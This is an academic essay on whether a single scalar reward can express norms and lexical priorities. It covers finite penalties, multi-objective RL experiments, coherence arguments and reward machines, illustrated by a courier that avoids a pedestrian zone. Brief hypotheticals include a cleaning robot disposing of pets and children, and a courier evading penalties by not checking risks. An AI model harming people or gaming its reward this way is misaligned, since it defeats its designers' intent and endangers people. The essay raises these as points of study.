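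Shakerinava and colleagues also compare the best policies for lexical rewards with those for constrained decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. They prove that this is also true for lexical rewards under a condition similar to discounting.

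Constrained problems offer no such guarantee. In Szepesvári's example, the agent must choose at random whether to move from the left state, and the best probability of moving depends on how often it starts there. If it starts there half the time, it should always move. If it starts there two-thirds of the time, it should move half the time, and at nine-tenths, one time in nine. The best choice on the left depends on how much credit toward the constraint the agent expects to earn by starting on the right. A courier with lexical priority cannot build up such credit, because a careful day never justifies an avoidable entry.

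Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the axioms. Lexical goals break only continuity, while constrained goals also break independence. The familiar properties of the best policies therefore do not depend on continuity. A designer can adopt lexical priority without having to accept random behaviour or a policy that changes with the starting point, which weakens one practical argument for insisting on a single number.

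However, the theorem requires discounting for every number on the list, including the one for safety. In the disaster model, a late disaster is as bad as an early one, so the theorem does not cover that model directly. If the task has a fixed number of steps, the designer can still find a deterministic plan by working backwards from the last step. But if the designer discounts entries to satisfy the theorem, the courier has a reason to put off an unavoidable entry for as long as possible, even if it delivers fewer parcels as a result.

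Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexical rewards remain difficult to optimise and suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, which may be uncommon. They add that a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a particular task in a known and fixed environment. In the two-route example, a penalty is enough if the designer knows the smallest nonzero risk that the fast route will ever carry.

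## Whether a large penalty can replace strict priority for norms

A defender of scalar reward can accept that no finite penalty puts the pedestrian zone ahead of parcels at every level of risk, and still deny that this matters. In any one town, a large enough penalty makes the courier behave as it would under strict priority. The defender can add that where the two lead to different behaviour, the courier usually behaves more sensibly under the penalty.

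### Why a finite penalty is enough in a known environment

Suppose that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the designer knows the probability of every transition. A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, so there are finitely many of them. Let T(π) be the expected task total of a policy π, and N(π) its expected number of violations. If the courier loses W for each violation, the policy scores

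T(π) − W × N(π)

Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest task totals, and let g be the smallest nonzero difference between any two policies' expected violations. Now compare two policies, A and B, where A has fewer expected violations. The difference in violations is at least g, and B's advantage on the task is at most D, so

score of A − score of B = W × [N(B) − N(A)] − [T(B) − T(A)] ≥ Wg − D

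If W is greater than D/g, A always scores higher. If the two policies have equal violations, the penalties cancel and the policy with the higher task total scores higher. The penalty therefore ranks the deterministic policies exactly as lexical priority does. A randomized policy cannot score higher than the best of them, because its score is an average of theirs.

The courier's three original plans deliver between 8 and 20 parcels, so D is 12. Their entries differ by at least one, so g is 1. D/g is therefore 12, and a penalty of 13 is certain to work. This is more than needed, since any penalty above 4 makes the long way round the best plan. For the fast and slow routes, D is 4 and g is the risk p, so D/g is 4/p, as before.

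This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that Markov rewards cannot reproduce lexical priority. Their theorem covers the ranking of all policies, including random ones. Two random policies can differ in expected violations by an arbitrarily small amount, so there is no smallest gap g between them.

Choices on a continuous scale can cause the same problem, even in a town the designer knows perfectly. Suppose the courier can drive at any distance from the edge of the zone, and that cutting its safety margin by x brings in x extra parcels but raises the probability of an entry by x². With a penalty of W per entry, its expected score changes by x − Wx², which is highest when x = 1/(2W). A larger penalty makes the courier more careful, but no finite penalty makes it keep the full margin. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plans a path past an unsafe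 region. The agent cuts through the region when it minimises path length plus a penalty for risk, but goes round it under lexical priority or a risk limit of zero.

### Calculating the penalty

Listing every policy is impractical even in small environments, since 20 states with 4 actions each allow about a trillion policies. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar published a better method in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). They give the agent one reward for its task, a penalty for breaking norms and a bonus for praiseworthy acts. They call a policy ethical if it does as well as possible on both the penalty and the bonus. To get the agent to learn the ethical policy that is best for the task, they look for an "ethical weight", a multiplier for the penalty and bonus that makes this policy optimal.

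They prove that such a weight exists in any finite environment where at least one policy is ethical, a condition they compare to the principle that "ought implies can". To find the weight, their algorithm first computes the policies that are optimal for some weight. It then picks the ethical one and solves for the weights at which that policy beats the others.

Their test environment is the Public Civility Game, in which an agent finds rubbish blocking its path. The agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every other step. It loses 10 if it throws the rubbish at another agent and gains 10 if it puts the rubbish in a bin. The algorithm found three policies:

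| Policy | Task | Norm penalty | Praise bonus | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Keeps the norm but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

An agent using Q-learning, a standard single-reward algorithm, learned to take the rubbish to the bin when the weight was just above 0.7. A weight of 0.24 is enough to stop the agent throwing rubbish at others, so most of the higher weight is needed to get it to use the bin.

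These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022), Rodriguez-Soto et al. returned to the same game with ethical rewards of 1 instead of 10, and the weight had to exceed 7. But they report training the agent with a weight of 0.71, which on the new scale would make throwing rubbish at the other agent the best policy. The agent's reported totals match the old scale, so the run probably used the old rewards. However, a designer who paired that weight with the new rewards in a real system would build an agent that breaks the norm.

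The weight needed also depends on which states the agent may be in. The thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the method to a simulated rescue. A weight of 0.53 is enough to guarantee ethical behaviour if every episode begins in the same state, but guaranteeing it from every state requires a weight of 3.56, nearly seven times as large.

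### A penalty for one town

All these calculations start from a complete description of the environment, but Bowling and colleagues define goals so that they "make no reference to the environment". The town's norm is such a goal, because the town wants the courier to stay out of the pedestrian zone wherever it works, including in streets that nobody has built yet.

A penalty fixed in advance can fail in new streets in two ways. First, the task may become more valuable, as when one shortcut before a holiday is worth 30 parcels. A designer can prevent this by scoring parcels with a formula that has a ceiling, such as parcels / (parcels + 1). Second, the risks may become so small that D/g exceeds the penalty. A ceiling on the task score does not prevent this, because g can shrink without limit.

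Whether this defeats the defender depends on whether the designer sees the town before choosing a penalty. Every finite town has a penalty that is large enough, but no single penalty is large enough for every town. The McGill slides that formalise the reward hypothesis use the easier version, in which the penalty can depend on the town, since they require only a reward function that realises a given task in a given environment. If realising a task means making the right policy optimal, the finite-penalty proof shows that reward can capture lexical priority in finite environments on that reading, but not on the one that Bowling and colleagues prefer.

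The easier version suits a robot in a fenced warehouse, where engineers can model the floor and recalculate the penalty whenever they move a shelf. It suits an agent in the open world much less, because the designer would have to know the smallest risk the agent will ever face.

In *Safety embedding*, a report on work in progress, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an agent reuses a weight on a different road. They trained a simulated car with one reward for progress and another for safety. The safety reward gives small positive amounts at each step for driving in the centre of a lane and for using the right-hand lane. It subtracts up to 0.7 per step for driving below 20 km/h, and 2,000 for crashing or leaving the road.

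The car first learned from the two separate rewards with a lexicographic algorithm, which raises the weight on safety whenever safety gets worse. This weight settled at about 5.7 by the end of training in each of three runs. The researchers then used that weight to merge the rewards into one and trained new cars on it, first on the same road and then on a road with an extra lane and obstacle.

| | Two rewards, first road | One reward, first road | One reward, new road |
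|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a crash | 98.7% | 100% | 98% |
| Episodes that reached the goal | 98.7% | 0% | 98% |
| Average speed (km/h) | 20.8 | 7.5 | 33.4 |
| Score for using the right-hand lane (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.0 |

On the first road, the single-reward car drove very slowly until time ran out. At 10 km/h, it would lose 0.35 per step for slowness but could earn up to 0.625 for its position on the road, so it could collect safety reward while making little progress. On the new road, it rarely crashed, but it stopped using the right-hand lane.

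Mayoral-Macau and colleagues think that both single-reward cars had settled into local optima, meaning policies that small changes do not improve. If so, these failures do not show that 5.7 was the wrong weight. The finite-penalty proof is about which policy is best, and a learning algorithm may never find that policy. The proof also does not strictly apply here, because steering and acceleration are continuous.

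### The case against strict priority

The defender also argues that a good designer would not want strict priority. Suppose one route has a probability of 0.0010000 of entering the pedestrian zone and brings in 1 parcel, while another has a probability of 0.0010001 and brings in 100. A courier that ranks plans first by risk takes the route with 1 parcel. Over ten million trips, this choice prevents one entry on average and brings in 990 million fewer parcels.

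Parcels matter to this courier only when two plans have exactly the same risk. Exact ties are common in small grid worlds, where many squares are perfectly safe, but rare on real roads. The courier would also usually be acting on noise, because the town would need records of roughly 100 billion trips to measure a risk of about 0.001 accurately enough to separate these two routes.

Philosophers have raised the same objection to moral theories with absolute prohibitions. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody can be sure whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, how likely must it be that the skier is innocent before the prohibition applies?

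Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with lexical priorities risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, becoming absurdly demanding or producing paradoxes. The courier could face any of these problems. If the norm forbids only actions that the courier is certain will lead to an entry, it hardly ever applies, because the courier is hardly ever certain. If the norm forbids any avoidable risk of entry, the courier gives up 99 parcels to reduce that risk by one in ten million.

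The remaining possibility is a threshold, which leads to the paradox. Suppose the norm forbids any errand with more than a 1% risk of an entry. Two errands with independent risks of 0.6% are each permissible, but the plan to run both has a risk of about 1.2% and is forbidden. Jackson and Smith raise this difficulty against thresholds.

In reinforcement learning, a natural way out is to apply the threshold to the policy as a whole. The courier then has one plan with one overall risk, so we don't have to ask whether each errand is permissible by itself. But the designer has to decide how much time the plan covers. A courier that runs one errand with a 0.6% risk every day has an 89% chance of at least one entry in a working year of 364 days. A limit of 1% on the whole year would keep it in the depot on almost all of those days.

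A different answer helps when doing nothing may also be wrong. Suppose shooting an innocent skier and failing to stop a murderous one are equally serious wrongs. The better option is then the one less likely to be a wrong, so the threshold is one half, and nobody has to say how bad either wrong is. The courier cannot use this answer, because a missed delivery is not a wrong comparable to an entry. The courier is more likely to deliver 10 parcels on the fast route and more likely to avoid an entry on the slow one, so neither route is better in every respect.

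Ignoring very small differences in risk looks like common sense, but it can make preferences go round in a circle. Suppose the courier disregards any difference below 0.0005 and has three routes:

| Route | Risk of an entry | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 1 |
| B | 0.0014 | 10 |
| C | 0.0018 | 100 |

It prefers B to A and C to B, because those differences in risk are too small to count. But it prefers A to C, because that difference, 0.0008, is large enough to count. No reward, or list of rewards in order of priority, can represent these circular preferences. Treating every risk below a fixed level as zero avoids the circle, but it makes the importance of risk jump suddenly at that level.

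In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends theories with moral constraints against the argument from risk. He distinguishes several kinds of theory that the debate had conflated and proves what is possible and impossible for them. Even if some version of an absolute norm survives, it will not be the plain lexical ranking of expected violations in the critics' examples. The argument from risk therefore weakens the practical case for that ranking. It does not help defenders of the "reward is enough" hypothesis on what a scalar can express, because the ranking is still a possible goal even if it is an unattractive one.

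### Rules between a penalty and strict priority

Most designers would want something in between, such as a norm that no number of delivered parcels can outweigh but that ignores negligible risks. A history-based reward can express such a rule only if the record shows whether the courier followed it.

A threshold on the risk of a whole plan fails this test because a history records whether the courier entered the zone, not how likely it was to enter. The threshold also violates independence, as does a limit on the average number of entries, because mixing safe days into a rejected plan can bring it under the limit. A history-based reward can't express either rule, though it can limit the entries that actually occur.

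A large penalty works much better for a rule about foreseen breaches, if the forecast is part of the record. Suppose an independent monitor estimates the risk of each stretch of road before the courier takes it, and the town forbids any stretch with an estimate above 1%. The reward can then subtract W for each forbidden choice. Suppose also that the courier always has a permitted alternative, and that the task value of the best and worst possible days differs by at most D.

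If a plan leads the courier to a forbidden choice, however unlikely that is, switching to permitted choices for the rest of the day loses at most D and avoids at least W in penalties. Whenever W is greater than D, switching is better, so the best plan never includes a forbidden choice that the courier could reach.

This argument does not depend on the probability of reaching that point, so the penalty does not have to grow as risks shrink. It also works in towns the designer has never seen, as long as the task's value has a ceiling and the courier always has a permitted option. The reward still does not reproduce lexical priority over every gamble, since it would rank a tiny chance of a forbidden choice above a sure loss of parcels. But the courier does not have to accept that gamble, because it can take the parcels and refuse the forbidden choice if it comes up.

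This is the best case for the defender, because many human norms are also about choices, such as not lying, not stealing and not driving through a red light. A person can keep them without controlling every consequence. But the rule inherits any faults in the monitor, and it allows an unlimited number of choices with a 0.9% risk. If the town relied on the courier's own forecasts instead, the courier could escape the penalty by not checking for risks. And if roadworks leave only forbidden stretches open, the courier is back to weighing the penalty against the value of the task.

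Intentions are harder to reward than forecasts. Two couriers could enter the zone with identical movements, one to save time and the other because it misread a sign. A reward based on those movements would have to be the same for both. The designer could add a log of each courier's planning to the record, but the reward's reliability would then depend on how accurate and readable the log is.

### Agents that rank conflicting norms

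A courier may also have norms that conflict with one another, such as staying out of the zone and making way for an ambulance. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend the finite-penalty result to any number of ranked values. They find a weight that merges the two lowest-ranked values into one reward, then merge that reward with the next value up, and repeat until only one reward is left.

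In a small example of theirs, an agent chooses among four actions, and weights of 4, 3 and 1 are enough to reproduce the ranking:

| Action | First value | Second value | Third value | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 47 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 33 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 26 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | 15 |

Another test of the method used a simulated car that ranks pedestrian safety first, a comfortable ride second and reaching its destination third. The algorithm returned weights of 0.55 for safety, 0.75 for comfort and 1 for the destination, the reverse of their priority order. A weight depends on the scale of the reward and on how much the agent could gain from a violation, so nobody can infer an agent's priorities from its weights alone. The car learned to avoid every pedestrian and every bump, and its total reward for the destination was 6, compared with the 10 it could have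 received by ignoring both.

But this experiment did not test a conflict between norms, because one policy was best for both safety and comfort. Reversing their order would have led to the same policy. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) report that the ethical behaviour of a car with the same three values does change with their order.

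The calculation takes much longer as values are added. In the 2023 tests, on grids seven squares wide in every dimension, it took about 6 seconds with four values, 49 seconds with five, 12 minutes with six and nearly 5 hours with seven. Almost all of that time was spent finding the policies that are optimal for some weight. Each extra value also multiplied the number of states by seven, so part of the increase comes from the larger grid.

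Other researchers keep norms out of the reward. As Rodriguez-Soto et al. recount, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed in 2017 that an agent should maximise its reward while satisfying norms written in logic. They doubted that an agent could infer from human behaviour alone that it has to follow certain norms. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) take nearly the opposite approach. Their agent learns social norms from demonstrations by different people and combines them with adjustable weights, so people can tune the compromise, but no norm has strict priority. They tested the agent on a delivery task and an emergency task with conflicting norms.

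The 2025 thesis on reason-based decisions compares a weighted agent with one that ranks its obligations. The ranking agent reasons about which moral obligation applies and gives one strict priority over the other. The weighted agent, which was trained on the total reward over whole episodes, learned that it could delay the rescue and still save the person in time.

This result favours the weighted agent, but its advantage comes from planning ahead and has little to do with merging the rewards. An agent that ranked whole plans by the chance of a successful rescue, and used its other aims only to break ties, could have made the same discovery. A delay that endangers nobody doesn't change the chance of a successful rescue, so the agent can spend that time on its other aims.

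## Whether history-based reward makes the hypothesis empty

The courier's reward may now depend on running totals, cameras at the pedestrian zone, a monitor's forecasts and a log of the courier's own planning. Each addition lets a single number express another norm. A critic can object that if reward may depend on everything that has happened, then whatever the courier does, someone can write down a reward that it maximises. Calling the courier a reward maximiser would then not rule out any behaviour.

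The charge of emptiness holds for claims about an agent's behaviour in the situations it meets, but not for claims about its preferences, which also cover how it ranks gambles and other options it may never face.

### Every policy maximises some reward

Suppose the courier circles the fountain all day and delivers nothing. Its policy is deterministic, so it prescribes exactly one action at each step. A reward function could give the courier 1 for taking that action and 0 otherwise. Circling the fountain would then get the maximum reward at every step, so it would be the best policy.

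This recipe needs a small change if a policy can end the day early. A courier whose policy is to drive three laps and then switch itself off might delay switching off to collect more reward. Giving a reward of 0 for each prescribed action and −1 for each departure removes that incentive. The total reward then can't exceed 0, and only a courier that never departs from the policy reaches 0.

The problem arises even without history-based reward. If a policy depends only on the current state, the reward this recipe produces depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markov. Using histories extends the recipe to policies that need memory, such as one that circles the fountain until the third complaint and then changes direction.

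Silver and colleagues grant that rewards can encode any behaviour, but they oddly cite Debreu's 1954 paper, the source of the classic proof that numbers cannot represent some preference orderings. Citing it conflates the claim about behaviour, which is true, with the claim that numbers can represent any preference ordering, which is not true in general.

No observed behaviour can therefore refute the bare claim that an agent maximises some reward. Even a squirrel that buried stones and starved would be maximising a reward for burying stones. The encoding also leaves the agent nothing to work out. Bowling and colleagues complain that if a policy defines the goal, computation only has to execute that policy, and they ask, "Surely intelligence involves more meaningful computation than this?"

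### Some preferences maximise no reward

No history-based reward can rank a gamble above both of its outcomes, as the coin toss between two districts showed. A claim that some reward represents an agent's preferences can therefore be false, and one way to test it is to look for a goal that strictly requires randomising.

No reward that depends only on deliveries fits a courier that gives up a parcel to let a coin choose its district. Suppose the courier would rather deliver 9 parcels in a district chosen by a coin toss than 10 in either district for certain, although within each district it prefers 10 parcels to 9. On average, the toss earns at most the reward for 9 parcels in the higher-reward district, which is less than the reward for 10 parcels there. A coin toss that gives nothing up does not rule out a delivery-based reward. If both districts earn the same reward, going north, going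 south and tossing are all optimal, and the courier may toss for no reason.

A defender could again record the toss in the history and reward it. Defenders can always do this unless both sides agree beforehand on what the history records. Bowling and colleagues meet this condition by defining histories over a fixed list of observations and actions. If anyone adds to the list after seeing the evidence, critics can again object that the hypothesis is empty.

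Random behaviour in nature is weak evidence for a similar reason. Silver and colleagues write that an agent facing adaptive rivals may have to randomise to avoid exploitation. But in their framework, an agent with unlimited memory never needs to, because a random policy earns an average of what deterministic policies earn. An agent may still need to randomise if its memory is too small for the best deterministic policy, or if it is guarding against the worst possible rival. An animal that behaves unpredictably could therefore be maximising reward with limited memory.

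Hamidi and Deacon grant that one number can combine many bodily needs, and that if the weights on those needs vary with circumstances, the state can be expanded to include the circumstances. Having many needs therefore does not test the hypothesis. They argue instead that evolution violates the completeness axiom, which requires that any two options be comparable, because there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. This is less convincing than their argument about constrained goals, because even if grass and grasshoppers cannot be ranked, each organism may still be able to compare all of its own options.

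When Bowling and colleagues use the word "trivially" about history-based reward, they mean that the reward hypothesis then needs no assumption beyond the four axioms of expected utility theory. Those axioms still exclude many preferences, so "trivially" doesn't mean that the hypothesis is empty. Their main theorem is about Markov reward, which requires a fifth axiom that excludes more preferences.

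### The parallel dispute about utility

AI safety researchers had already debated the same point in terms of utility. Some argued that a very intelligent agent would avoid dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. They concluded that the agent would look like an expected utility maximiser, which would be dangerous if its goals were even slightly wrong.

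In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah answered that this conclusion is too weak to be alarming. If the utility of an action after a given history is 1 when the agent's policy would take that action and 0 otherwise, then every agent maximises its utility, including one that nobody would describe as having a goal.

Even so, Shah argues, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has content, because most of its axioms are about gambles. In a deterministic world, an observer sees only which history the agent ends up with, and can satisfy the axioms by ranking that history first. The axioms rule something out only when the observer also knows how the agent chooses between gambles. For reward, too, the content lies in preferences between gambles.

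A defender might reply that preferences without a utility function are self-defeating, so no intelligent agent would keep them. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what follows if a preference satisfies their axioms, but neither they nor the later theorists cited on this point showed that an agent that violates the axioms must pursue dominated strategies. The courier that gives up a parcel for a fair toss may be unusual, but that does not make it irrational. A defender has to count it as a counterexample or give some other reason to exclude it.

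The replies to Shah mostly try to restore content by requiring more than the existence of a utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments may count against behaviour they don't rule out. They don't rule out a creature that twitches on the ground, because it could want exactly those twitches in exactly those circumstances. But pressure to become more coherent may still push most creatures towards pursuing outcomes. The title of a later version of Shah's post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, is compatible with this, since coherence arguments could make goal-directed behaviour more likely without entailing it.

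Another answer is to restrict what the agent may value. *A simple toy coherence theorem* assigns value only to the final state of a deterministic task, not to the steps before it. Suppose a courier can reach any district at any step but always stays where it is. If staying is optimal when it starts in the north, ending there must be at least as good as ending in the south. If staying is also optimal when it starts in the south, ending there must be at least as good as ending in the north. The same holds for every pair of districts, so the courier's behaviour is optimal only if it values them all equally. Under this restriction, behaviour alone can rule out the claim that the courier cares where it ends up.

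A reward that depends only on the final state is too limited for a defender of the hypothesis who wants reward to express norms. Norms are often about how an agent does its task, and such a reward would leave those norms out. For example, a courier that cuts through a pedestrian zone and one that goes round it finish at the same address, so both would get the same reward.

Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, proposes a simplicity test instead. Under this test, a system is goal-directed if describing it as a utility maximiser predicts its behaviour in fewer words than describing its mechanism. Shah's utility function fails because it contains the whole policy. "It wants to deliver parcels" may pass, since together with a street map it predicts what the courier will do at thousands of junctions.

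### Roitblat's complaint about the 2021 paper

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Roitblat calls the reward-is-enough hypothesis itself "so vague as to be almost meaningless". On Roitblat's reading, Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. Roitblat compares them to the student in Molière's play who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue.

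Some of the defenders' statements fit this description. Sutton told Hanson in the AIhub conversation that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The 2021 paper also asserts that if an environment needs social intelligence, reward maximisation will produce it. This is true by definition if "needs" means that agents cannot maximise reward without it.

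The defenders answer that they are making a much stronger claim, that abilities arise from simple rewards nobody designed to produce them. No definition guarantees that, since a reward for collecting round pebbles might have required only sharp eyes and patience. Sutton told Hanson that "you can have a simple goal and yet achieve enormous complexity," and gave the examples of checkmate, which leads a program to subtle ideas about the safety of its pieces, and reproduction, which has led to every kind of organism.

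Roitblat's deeper worry is that rewards explain actions only after the fact. One of Roitblat's examples suggests how to avoid this. Some anthropologists explained Aztec human sacrifice as a response to a shortage of meat. If the purpose had been to feed hungry people, the Aztecs would have shared the meat widely, but only privileged people, who already had enough food, ate it. This evidence could count against the explanation because it named a particular benefit. If its supporters had said only that sacrifice had some benefit, the evidence could not have counted against them.

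The squirrel case is like the Aztec case if Silver and colleagues commit to hunger as the squirrel's reward, and they do treat hunger this way in their figure and text. But they also offer several other rewards as alternatives. The difficulty is greater with people. When Hanson raised singing and dancing, for which the rewards "seem non-existent", Sutton replied that simple goals can produce complexity, but he later conceded that "we don't know what our rewards are". Until someone names those rewards, the claim that human abilities serve reward is hard to test.

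Roitblat also argues that AlphaZero owed much of its success to its designers, who gave it the rules, a way to represent the board and a method for searching moves. Roitblat is wrong to suggest that Silver and colleagues think learning begins from a blank slate. They allow for innate knowledge and mention a newborn gazelle that has to run from a lion. The AlphaZero example still matters for testing the hypothesis, because if designers supplied an ability at the start, its presence is not evidence that reward produced it.

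### Whether the two replies fit together

The defenders answer Vamplew and colleagues by allowing rewards with memory, monitors and logs, so that one number can express norms. Their answer to Roitblat creates a difficulty for this, because there they rely on rewards as simple as +1 for collecting a pebble to show that their hypothesis has content. The more detail a reward contains, the less surprising it is when the agent's behaviour shows the same detail.

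Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, illustrates this with the kitchen robot. A robot that maximises cleanliness might get rid of the pets and children that make the mess. The designer can add constraints to the reward, but somebody has to think of them and check them again when the family gets a new pet. Glukhov argues that adding constraints brings back the specialised problem formulations that Silver and colleagues wanted to replace. Glukhov also argues that if entrepreneurs' reward has to include the whole complexity of their surroundings, nobody can identify what they are maximising.

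Suppose a town lowers a courier's reward whenever the courier comes too close to a pedestrian. The town needs a system that recognises pedestrians to compute this reward. If the courier then learns to recognise them too, this resembles the case Silver and colleagues set aside as uninteresting, in which a designer rewards an agent for identifying objects. A courier that learned to recognise pedestrians only because collisions delay its parcels would be much better evidence for their hypothesis.

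The two replies are compatible, however. A designer could use history-based reward to express the courier's norms and still expect the courier to become capable, because it will usually need to read signs and plan a route even after a norm is added to its reward for parcels.

Defenders cannot change the reward to fit each objection and still count the results as support. If squirrels do put avoiding hawks before finding nuts, a defender may answer that their reward includes a large penalty for exposure to hawks. This answer is legitimate, but the defender now assumes that priority and can no longer explain it by the squirrels' hunger.

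A reward can also depend on history without being complex. The doubling fine needs one counter, the smaller of two district totals needs two, and choosing opposite actions needs a record of a single choice. All three rewards take a line or two to write down. A reward for an arbitrary policy with memory can be much longer. If an agent sees one of two observations at each step, a deterministic policy has to specify an action for 2,046 possible sequences of observations over ten steps, and for more than two billion over thirty. A defender can therefore keep both replies by allowing rewards that depend on the past but requiring them to be short.

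### Restrictions that keep the claim testable

Counting policies shows how much such a requirement can rule out. In the earlier case of 20 states and 4 actions, it takes 40 bits to specify one of the trillion or so deterministic policies, and therefore 40 bits to specify a reward that encodes an arbitrary one. Only 1,024 descriptions are 10 bits long. If each describes a reward with a single best policy, then the claim that an agent maximises one of these rewards is compatible with about one policy in a billion. The condition that each reward has a single best policy is needed because a reward of 0 for everything has a very short description and makes every policy optimal.

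Requiring the reward to be computable achieves much less. If a computer can run a deterministic policy, it can also compute the reward that encodes it, by running the policy and checking whether the agent took the same action. Limiting the reward's memory helps only if the limit is tighter than the agent's own, since a reward with as much memory as the policy can track what the policy would do. Bowling and colleagues warn that a bounded observer may be unable to compute a history-based reward, but this is a practical limit on designers. It excludes rewards for very elaborate behaviour, but ordinary behaviour still cannot test the hypothesis.

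Simplicity is hard to measure because the length of a description depends on the language and on how much of the world it can take for granted. Silver and colleagues call the kitchen robot's reward a measure of cleanliness, and a footnote suggests that a person could judge it by occasional inspection. "Whatever the inspector reports" is a very short rule, but a machine that had to reproduce the inspector's judgement would need an enormous program. Abel and Ho remark that description length and computational complexity have so far been somewhat absent from theories that start from preferences, so defenders of the hypothesis have no agreed measure to adopt.

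An observer also cannot recover an agent's reward simply by looking for the shortest account of its behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider agents that may plan badly. The same behaviour could come from a perfect planner with a reward for exactly that behaviour, from a planner that minimises the negative of that reward, or from a mechanism that ignores reward altogether. All three accounts are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour, and may well be shorter than the true account of a person's wants and mistakes. The observer therefore also needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goals.

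Experiments can provide some of the evidence that observation lacks. Abel and Ho describe reward devaluation, in which researchers remove the reward from an outcome, for instance by moving the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops going to the old place was probably pursuing water, while one that keeps going was probably following a habit. A reward that encodes the rat's whole policy fits either result, because one can write it afterwards to match whatever the rat did. A reward for water, specified beforehand, fits only the first result, provided the rat has had a chance to learn that the water moved.

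The 2021 hypothesis is easier to test on artificial agents than on animals because the designer chooses the agent's reward and so knows what it is. But if a courier rewarded for delivering parcels never learns to talk, defenders can still reply that its town did not require language or that it was not maximising reward well enough. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving a second courier the ability to talk and comparing their deliveries. If the second courier delivers no more parcels than the first, talking did not increase reward in that town, and repeated results of this kind in rich environments would count against the hypothesis. If the second courier delivers more, talking did increase reward and the first courier failed to learn it, which would count against the further conjecture that learning by trial and error produces such abilities in practice.

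## What it costs to learn from history-based reward

A history-based reward can exist mathematically even if nobody could write it down. Suppose the courier sees one of 10 observations at each step and chooses among 4 actions. Each step then has 40 possible combinations of observation and action, so a task of 20 steps has 40²⁰ possible histories, or about 10³². No designer can list a reward for each history, and no agent will experience more than a tiny fraction of them. A usable reward has to group histories and give every history in a group the same reward.

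Most norms allow this because they depend on very little of the past. To know whether the courier still owes someone an apology, the town only has to remember one yes-or-no fact, whatever else happened that day.

### Turning a norm into a small machine

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives designers a standard way to write such rewards. A reward machine is a finite state machine, like the reward bundles that repaired the opposite-actions task. A detector identifies which events have just occurred in the environment. These events move the machine from state to state, and a further rule sets the reward. In the general version, each machine state supplies a Markov reward function. A simpler version assigns a single number to each move between states, which is enough here.

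In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to "has coffee" when the robot reaches the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the machine stops and gives no reward.

Now take the norm "after entering the zone, leave within three steps and report it". The sentence does not fix when the report is due or what happens to a courier that overstays, so the designer has to decide. Suppose the report is due on the first step after leaving, and each step in breach of the norm costs 10. Five states are enough:

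| Machine state | What the courier does | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | Stays outside | All clear | 0 |
| All clear | Enters the zone | Three steps left | 0 |
| Three steps left | Stays inside | Two steps left | 0 |
| Two steps left | Stays inside | One step left | 0 |
| One step left | Stays inside | One step left | −10 |
| Three, two or one left | Leaves the zone | Report due | 0 |
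| Report due | Reports from outside the zone | All clear | 0 |
| Report due | Anything else | Report due | −10 |

A courier that enters on step 5 loses nothing if it leaves on step 7 and reports on step 8, but it loses 10 if it is still inside on step 8, and 10 more for each further step it stays. The same movement inside the zone can therefore bring a penalty of 0 or 10, so the reward is not Markov if the state contains only the courier's position, but it is Markov if the state also includes the machine's state.

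The designer could also write the norm in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events:

always (if it enters, then it is outside within 3 steps) and always (if it leaves, then it reports at the next step)

This formula can be turned into a machine whose states record what the courier must still do. On entering, it must be outside within 3 steps. If it is still inside one step later, it must be outside within 2 steps, and after another step inside, within 1 step. On leaving, it must report at the next step. These four requirements, plus the state in which nothing is required, are the five states in the table. Toro Icarte and colleagues cite work that partly automates such translations from several languages. A machine can also give larger penalties for longer stays, whereas a formula only separates histories that satisfy it from those that do not.

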